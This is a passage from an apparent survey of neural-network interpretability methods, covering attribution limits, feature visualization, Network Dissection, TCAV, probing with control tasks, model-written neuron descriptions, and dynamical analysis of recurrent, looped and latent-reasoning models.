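One reply to these theorems is that the networks people use are less varied than the proofs allow. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows when this helps. The analysis starts with every function in a class that gives the observed output at the input, then keeps only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of outputs on other inputs than the original set could.

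By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function. A tiny change to the function around an input can give it any gradient there without changing its output at the other inputs being checked. Limiting both the size of the gradient and how fast it can change fixes this, but limiting its size alone does not. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. For arbitrary differentiable functions and trees of unlimited depth, collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't help. These results are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work.

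Restricting the possible functions can make a score more informative. In the one-feature example, suppose the user knows that the slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. A score of 1 then proves that the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, which rules out g. But a score of 0 still doesn't settle whether the output rises or falls at 1, because it is compatible with both h, which rises there, and min(x, 1 − x), which falls. The user also needs evidence that the slope limit holds for the network at hand. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did poorly even on trained networks, so training did not provide enough of a restriction.

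Attribution scores can be misread even when the model is linear. Suppose x₁ is a patient's true condition plus measurement noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the condition perfectly by using x₂ to cancel the noise, so x₂ gets a non-zero score even though it is statistically unrelated to the condition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that behave this way. The score correctly shows that the model uses x₂, but a doctor could mistake it for evidence that x₂ is related to the disease.

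Another option is to give up one of the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness, keeps linearity, and builds scores from functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but that doesn't guarantee that its scores predict the effect of a change.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first choosing a specific question, then running the network on altered inputs to answer it. To test whether a feature has any effect within a range, they sample random values from that range. The test also requires a limit on how steep the function can be, because a very narrow spike could fall between the samples.

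For example, suppose the range is 0.05 wide, the slope is at most 1, and the user cares about changes in output of 0.01 or more. Such a change must affect a part of the range at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the total. Each random value then has at least a one-in-five chance of revealing the effect, and 11 values will reveal it at least 91% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

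The theorem does not apply to direct queries because they use the network's outputs near the input, which a complete and linear score can leave undetermined. A limit on steepness alone would not fix this problem with the scores, because none of f, g and h is steeper than 2.

Attributions can still suggest which queries to make. Günther and colleagues accept them as heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs, and the theorem doesn't rule out this use, because it covers only conclusions drawn from the score alone. If a high score suggests that a classifier relies on a watermark, someone can test this by removing the watermark. Low scores are riskier, because a feature that scores zero may never be checked, and h shows that such a feature can have a strong effect.

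A low score is better evidence when it holds across many inputs. For the function h, the score is 0 at x = 1 but −0.5 at x = 0.5. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that if a feature's SHAP values are close to zero on average, some function that ignores the feature gives nearly the same outputs. The average has to cover an extended distribution in which the features vary independently, including combinations that never occur in the data. This is consistent with the result about finite numbers of explanations, because the average covers the whole distribution.

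### What a published score must state

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to five choices that users rarely see and argue that researchers should state these choices whenever they publish scores.

| Choice to state | Question it answers | Example of its effect |
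|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | An ignored copy of another feature gets a SHAP value of 0 or 0.25 |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | A black baseline credits the white background, a white one the black object |
| Path | By what route does the baseline become the input? | Two interchangeable features get ½ each, or 1 and 0 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME gives the same feature 1/3 or 0.09 |
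| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network, and how is it divided? | An LSTM gate gets none of a product's relevance, or half |

Stating these choices lets other researchers reproduce a score and see why another method gave a different one. It doesn't show whether the output would rise with the feature, because f and g have the same score under the same choices. To support a claim that it would, a researcher would also have to report a limit on how the network can behave between the baseline and the input, or the results of changing the feature and running the network again.

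## What individual units and layers respond to

Attribution methods score the parts of an input. To find out what a network has computed from that input, researchers have to look at its activations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) compares the study of activations to early neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded to edges. An artificial network is easier to study because a researcher can record the response of every neuron to millions of images.

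### Finding or making images that activate a neuron

The simplest method is to run the network on a large dataset and look at the images that activate a neuron most. If the top images all show boats, the neuron may detect boats. But most photographs of boats also contain water, and the images alone can't show which of the two the neuron responds to.

Feature visualization creates an image instead of searching for one. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009. The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Researchers usually add a penalty, as in this objective from *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022):

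x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here f(x) is the activation, R(x) is the penalty and λ sets its strength. For the toy neuron h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂), the gradient is (1, 3) wherever the neuron is on, so without a penalty the inputs would grow without limit. With R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = ½, the best input is (1, 3), which equals the neuron's weights. A neuron deep in a network has no such simple solution.

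Without a penalty or other constraint, optimising an image to activate a deep neuron mostly produces noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes three kinds of remedy. One penalises or blurs fine detail, which also removes real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. The third uses a generative model to keep the image realistic, but this makes it unclear which details come from the network and which from the generative model.

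In a typical convolutional classifier, images optimized to activate early layers show edges and simple textures, and those for later layers show parts of objects and then whole objects. A single image can give the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, the optimized image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images and also optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The dataset images that activated the neuron included one of a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture. Another neuron was polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and cars.

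Synthetic images made to show what a neuron responds to can help people predict its activations, but photographs can help more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw images that strongly or weakly activate a neuron, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested how well people could tell what causes a high activation, a task in which synthetic images should have had an advantage. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images, and synthetic images did not help significantly more than other kinds of image.

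The chance level in the first kind of test is higher than it appears. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the neuron. People chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In an earlier study, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. ResNet-50 is therefore 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer more than 26, which reverses their order. The higher baselines don't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, since that comparison used the same neurons for both.

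Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. They studied features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the activations of six vision transformers, rather than single neurons. The median score for clicking was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so a description that feels right to its writer may still be wrong.

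Synthetic images may also activate a neuron by a different route through the network than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations for a synthetic image of a class, such as "crocodile", with those for photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The researchers also found that 156 neurons in ResNet-50 (0.69% of the total) never activated on any ImageNet training image. Visualizations of a few of these neurons looked just like those of active ones, so a neuron can have a convincing visualization even if it plays no role in classifying those images.

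### Counting neurons that match a concept

Looking at pictures is slow, and people may disagree about what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison for convolutional networks. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled the pixels, or in some cases the whole image, with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron the method then takes four steps:

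1. Record the neuron's feature map for every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all its activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the highlighted area M with the area L of each concept, using intersection over union: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both areas summed over all images.

The neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Suppose the neuron highlights 5,000 of the million pixels in the images, lamps cover 8,000, and the two areas share 2,500. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,500 = 10,500 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.24 and the neuron counts as a lamp detector. It would still count with an overlap of just over 500 pixels, since 500 / 12,500 = 0.04, even though about nine-tenths of the area it highlights would not be lamps.

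The threshold also biases the method against common concepts. A neuron highlights about 0.5% of the pixels, so its IoU with a colour that covers 20% of them can't exceed 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025, even if every highlighted pixel has that colour.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels against people's descriptions of neurons in AlexNet. The table covers the neurons for which people agreed on a meaning.

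| Layer of AlexNet | Neurons with an agreed meaning | Colour or texture | Material or part | Object or scene | Approval of the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 15 | 124 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 26 | 141 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 24 | 135 | 71% |

The shift from colours and textures to objects and scenes is consistent with the synthetic images. The automatic labels were best in the last layer. Even there, people preferred descriptions written by other people, which had 91% approval.

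To compare architectures, Zhou and colleagues counted the different concepts that neurons in the last convolutional layer matched. ResNet matched the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG came first when they divided each count by the number of neurons. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more concept detectors than those trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

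Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation lost no information, yet the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. So in this network, training had aligned concepts with individual neurons far more than chance would.

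Critics doubt that neurons that match a concept should be called detectors. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined the neurons with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks. On a stricter measure of selectivity, one scored zero and none reached 0.75, the threshold earlier work had used to define an object detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron for that concept.

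Researchers can test whether a network uses particular neurons by switching them off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with VGG-16, trained to recognise scenes. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were set to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the network used those neurons, but not that their labels are exact. A neuron labelled "snow" might respond to any bright white surface and matter just as much for ski resorts.

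### Concepts as directions

Network Dissection can only find concepts labelled in its dataset, and it only looks for them in single neurons. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that lets users define a concept by supplying examples, and looks for it in a whole layer. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

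The next step measures how the logit for "zebra" changes when the activations move a little in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h computes the logit from them. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that moving the activations towards "striped" nearly always raises the logit.

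Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if the "concept" pictures were chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), researchers now compare the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures, and require p < 0.01.

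The score for "striped" in zebras passed the test, but a high score for "dotted" did not. Kim and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the class name written in the image, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the score for one type of bleeding was high for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the moderate grade. Consistent with that score, the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

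TCAV counts only the sign of S, so its score is unstable when a concept has little effect. In the toy network with output y = 2h₁ + 5h₂, the gradient at the hidden layer is always (2, 5). If v is (0.93, −0.37), S is 0.01 for every input and the TCAV score is 1. If v is (0.92, −0.39), S is −0.11 and the score is 0. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that more examples don't solve the problem for a neutral concept. The vector becomes stable and S approaches zero, but S is still as likely to be positive as negative. They replace the sign with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, the two vectors score 0.50 and 0.46, both close to the 0.5 that a concept with no effect would score.

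### Probes

The linear classifier inside TCAV is a probe. If a probe predicts a property accurately on new examples, the layer it was trained on contains information about that property. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate at every layer of an image classifier, while those for objects improved in later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained probes on language models using true and false statements. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, probes on the middle layers predicted truth best.

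A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the property. Suppose h₂ is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 otherwise, but every later weight on h₂ is zero. A probe would detect the tense perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on h₂. In practice, a layer that preserves most of its input also preserves most of what can be worked out from that input, whether or not the network uses it.

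A powerful probe can even do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own ability to learn. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. For example, each word in the vocabulary might get a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

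selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why the subtraction matters. A probe on a Llama model ranked the right colour of an object among its top ten answers 82% of the time, but the control scored 88%. For naming an object's category, a probe on a Gemma model had a selectivity of 0.74. Adding a vector to the activations could make most of the models perform the colour task, even though no probe could read the task's answers from their activations. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a layer plays no part in a task.

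A probe's control has to target the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B into runs where the models answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only clue.

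The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so the activations contained information about success beyond their position. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used a similar control for models that process images, assigning random answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. In all five versions of a vision-language model, selectivity was above 25 percentage points where the model produces its answer, but below 10 at an earlier step where it feeds an internal vector back to itself.

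Control tasks don't detect when a probe has learned the wrong property. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. When they subtracted the average activations for questions with no answer from those for questions with the right one, the resulting direction mostly indicated that an answer was present. On Gemma-2-2B, it identified the right option only 28% of the time, compared with 67% when they subtracted the activations for wrong answers instead. They originally concluded that models hold more information about correctness than their outputs use. The paper has since been retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so that conclusion no longer stands as first stated, and the numbers may have changed too.

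Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the network uses the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the responses to the problem that probes detect what a network encodes, not what it uses. The idea is to erase the property and see whether the output changes. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

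h′ = h − (h · w) w

Removing the probe direction w = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). But if the second coordinate also encodes the property, a new probe can still find it there, and the network may still use it. Researchers therefore keep training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the property. A fair comparison also removes the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations can change the output. Even after repeated removal, the activations may contain information about the property that no linear probe can read.

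### Descriptions written by language models

A probe requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 propose the descriptions itself, for neurons in other language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
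2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 8 on the tokens "the", "cat", "a" and "car". The description "words for cats" might lead to predictions of 0, 10, 0 and 0, which correlate at 0.58 with the actual values. A description that covers both cats and cars could score close to 1. The OpenAI researchers found that many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and that scores fell for larger models. They also acknowledged that the descriptions are based on correlation and don't explain how a neuron affects the output.

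The approach spread quickly, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their own features directly. Both still rely on the correlation between simulated and actual activations. Other researchers have added simpler tests. In one, called detection, a language model reads a description and predicts which passages would activate the feature.

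Recent scores, which look high, are hard to compare with those from 2023 because most researchers now describe sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable the scores are. For features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across text collections. Scores for individual features were much less stable. The random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%.

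Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation score, so the score responds to meaning. But when features were scored on two random sets of passages, the ten best from each set overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Using a single run to choose which features to study would therefore be almost the same as choosing at random.

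## How recurrent networks store information over time

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron describes its response at one moment. This leaves out much of how a recurrent network works, because the network applies the same weights at every step and carries a state forward. Someone who knows exactly what one step does may still not know whether the third word of a review affects the state 300 words later, so researchers also study how the state changes from step to step.

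### Cells that track quotation marks and sentiment

One approach is to look at single memory cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured each character of the text by the value of one cell. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training had passed gradients back through only 100 steps. The researchers suggested that the cell had learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

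The network's predictions suggest that it used such information. Line breaks in the novel come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters. But Karpathy and colleagues didn't switch off the cells, so they didn't show that these cells were responsible.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They had trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. A threshold on this one unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When the researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, the network produced mostly positive or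 mostly negative reviews, respectively.

Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers on the other units alone. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of single sentences, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit. So the information was also available elsewhere in the state. However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so it could still influence the other units at every step. Their result is compatible with the unit's strong effect on generated text.

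Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. The accuracy of a classifier that used the network's final state dropped from 91.8% to 52.2%, while the accuracy of one that used the average of all the states stayed at about 89%. The final state depended heavily on the most recent words. To explain such effects, researchers need to know how quickly information fades from different parts of the state.

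### Fixed points

The simplest recurrent network has a single number as its state:

h(t+1) = a · h(t) + x(t)

Suppose h starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1 and −1. If a = 1, the state ends at 1, the sum of the inputs. If a = 0.9, it goes from 1 to 1.9 to 0.71, because each step shrinks what was there before. After k more steps, a fraction aᵏ of an input remains. For a = 0.9 this is 35% after ten steps. The usual summary is the time constant, the number of steps after which about 37% is left:

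τ = 1 / |ln a|

This gives 9.5 steps for a = 0.9 and about 1,000 for a = 0.999.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero. If a = 1, every number is a fixed point, so the network can store any number. If a = 0.9, the only fixed point is 0, and the state decays toward it.

Nonlinear networks can have several separate fixed points. Consider h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)). With no input, its fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. Near 0 the slope of the update is 2, so small deviations double at each step and the state moves away. Near ±0.96 the slope is 0.17, so deviations quickly vanish. The network therefore stores one bit. If the state is −0.96, a single input of 1 moves it to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96. A single input of 3 moves it to 0.79, past the unstable point at 0, and it then settles at 0.96.

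In *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), this kind of analysis is extended to networks with hundreds of units. For a network with the update F, the step-by-step version of the method has three stages:

1. Start from many states that the network visits during its task, and use gradient descent to minimise q(h) = |h − F(h, 0)|². The minimum is zero at a fixed point and small at a "slow point", where the state barely moves.
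2. At each point found, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that shows how a small change in each part of the state affects every part at the next step.
3. Find the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Each one plays the role of a for one pattern of activity, called a mode. A mode fades if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, persists if it is close to 1, and grows if it is larger.

Simply running the network would find only the stable points, since the state moves away from the others. Minimising q finds both kinds.

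Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddle points, with a single unstable direction that led towards a different memory on each side. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle point and finally crossed to the new memory. The saddle points acted as thresholds, like the 0 in the one-bit example.

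### A line of fixed points for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to four recurrent designs, each trained on three sets of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review had 175 words. The network therefore added up evidence as it read, almost as the one-number update does with a = 1.

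Researchers call such a line of fixed points a line attractor, because the state returns to the line after being pushed off it. With more than two classes, the line becomes a surface. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories have an attractor with N − 1 dimensions. N − 1 dimensions are enough because only the differences between the classes' totals matter.

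A running total ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". The LSTM classified 95.1% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that only counts words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an unknown mechanism for negation accounted for the gap. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for such a mechanism in an artificial task where "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened only the next one. Besides the slow mode that did the adding, the trained network had modes that faded quickly after "not" and "extremely".

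The linear description is also only approximate. A single step of the linearized LSTM was off by about 10%, and these errors built up until the linearized version classified reviews much worse than the original. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, and that a linear approximation around such a point isn't valid even locally. It instead fits a low-dimensional nonlinear model to the network's activity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds, so the objection about thresholds is weaker in their case.

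### Extracting an automaton

If a network stores a few separate memories instead of a continuous total, a diagram of states and transitions, called a finite automaton, may describe it completely. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It switches state at every 1 and keeps its state at every 0.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build the automaton by querying the network with the L* algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which takes one forward pass. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, and must return a counterexample if it doesn't. Checking every string is impossible because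 there are infinitely many.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the check of whether L*'s proposed automaton matches the network. They divide the network's state space into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the second automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stops when the two automata are equivalent, though both could still differ from the network.

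The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method could not describe this network. After about three minutes it proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. A network that has learned a rule imperfectly may not match any small automaton.

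Other networks need to count without limit. To check whether brackets match, a network can add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one, as the update with a = 1 would. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports LSTM cells that count this way. A finite automaton needs a separate state for each nesting depth, so each counterexample extended Weiss and colleagues' automaton by one level, and it had reached a depth of eight when time ran out.

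The original method also requires trying every symbol from every state, which is impractical for a vocabulary of thousands of words. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) therefore develops a version that learns from recorded runs and can handle very large or infinite alphabets. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the query method to transformers.

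### A network that plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC plays the game well after training by trial and error, without being given a model of how moves change the board. It has three convolutional LSTM layers, which run three times before each move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes to predict which way a box would later move from each square. The probes were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its state so that the probe predicted a different direction. The box followed the edited plan in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.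 A probe for the player's own movements was also fairly accurate, but the same kind of edit worked only 7% of the time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) independently found that editing the plan could steer the agent.

The agent sometimes walked in circles before making a push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, which suggests that the extra steps gave it time to improve the plan.

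Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan directly in the network's channels, without probes. A channel for "right", for example, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Of the 96 channels, 59 were path channels, which held parts of paths. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

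Some convolution weights grow the plan by extending a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it so that another can take its place. If two paths compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Based on this account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though 21 channels remain unexplained.

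### Mamba, RWKV and looped transformers

Like Mamba, the language model RWKV uses a recurrent state instead of standard attention. Many tools for transformers can still run on both. Probes need only recorded activations, and lenses, which turn intermediate activations into scores for words, can use the residual stream. Attention maps have no direct counterpart in either model. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, needs care because replacing the vector at one word does not change what the state already holds from earlier words.

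In Mamba, the matrix Aₜ multiplies the old state at each step, so a researcher can read from it how much of the state is kept. Because Aₜ depends on the input, the model might keep 99% of a value at one word and 10% at the next, so no single time constant describes its memory.

Looped transformers are recurrent in depth, passing their vectors through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models for 128 loops. Three settled quickly at fixed points, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In those three, each layer in the block had its own fixed point, so the vectors eventually followed the same cycle in every loop, and the attention patterns also stopped changing.

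The three stable models feed the original input back in at every loop. In the one-number update, a constant input x gives a fixed point at x / (1 − a) whenever a is between 0 and 1. For a version of Llama converted to run in loops, the largest eigenvalue in the linear part of the update was 0.48. If that part acted alone, five loops would shrink a deviation to about 2.5% of its original size. Ouro lacks this repeated input, but its way of rescaling vectors may also contribute to its instability, since untrained models with the same rescaling were unstable even with the repeated input.

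Words in a text settle after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that in Huginn, one of the stable models, later words can settle before earlier ones, and a word's position correlates only weakly with the number of loops it needs (0.14). *Solve the Loop* (2026) builds models that keep looping until the state almost stops changing. A fixed point in these models shows that further loops would barely change the state, but not how the model reached its answer.

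### Reasoning in hidden states

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. Latent-reasoning models replace some or all of these steps with hidden vectors, which they feed back in as input in place of tokens. This can save computation, but it leaves no text for a person to check at those steps, so researchers have tried to decode the vectors. In the Coconut model, they found signs of a search that explores several paths at once and gradually narrows to the right one. In another model, CODI, they could read off intermediate results of arithmetic.

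*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these patterns explain the models' answers. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 small on school arithmetic problems and a task that requires following links in a graph. One control used learned tokens in place of the hidden vectors and fed nothing back. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and the researchers could recover intermediate results from its activations more often than from CODI's. They then removed the hidden steps and measured accuracy again.

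| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
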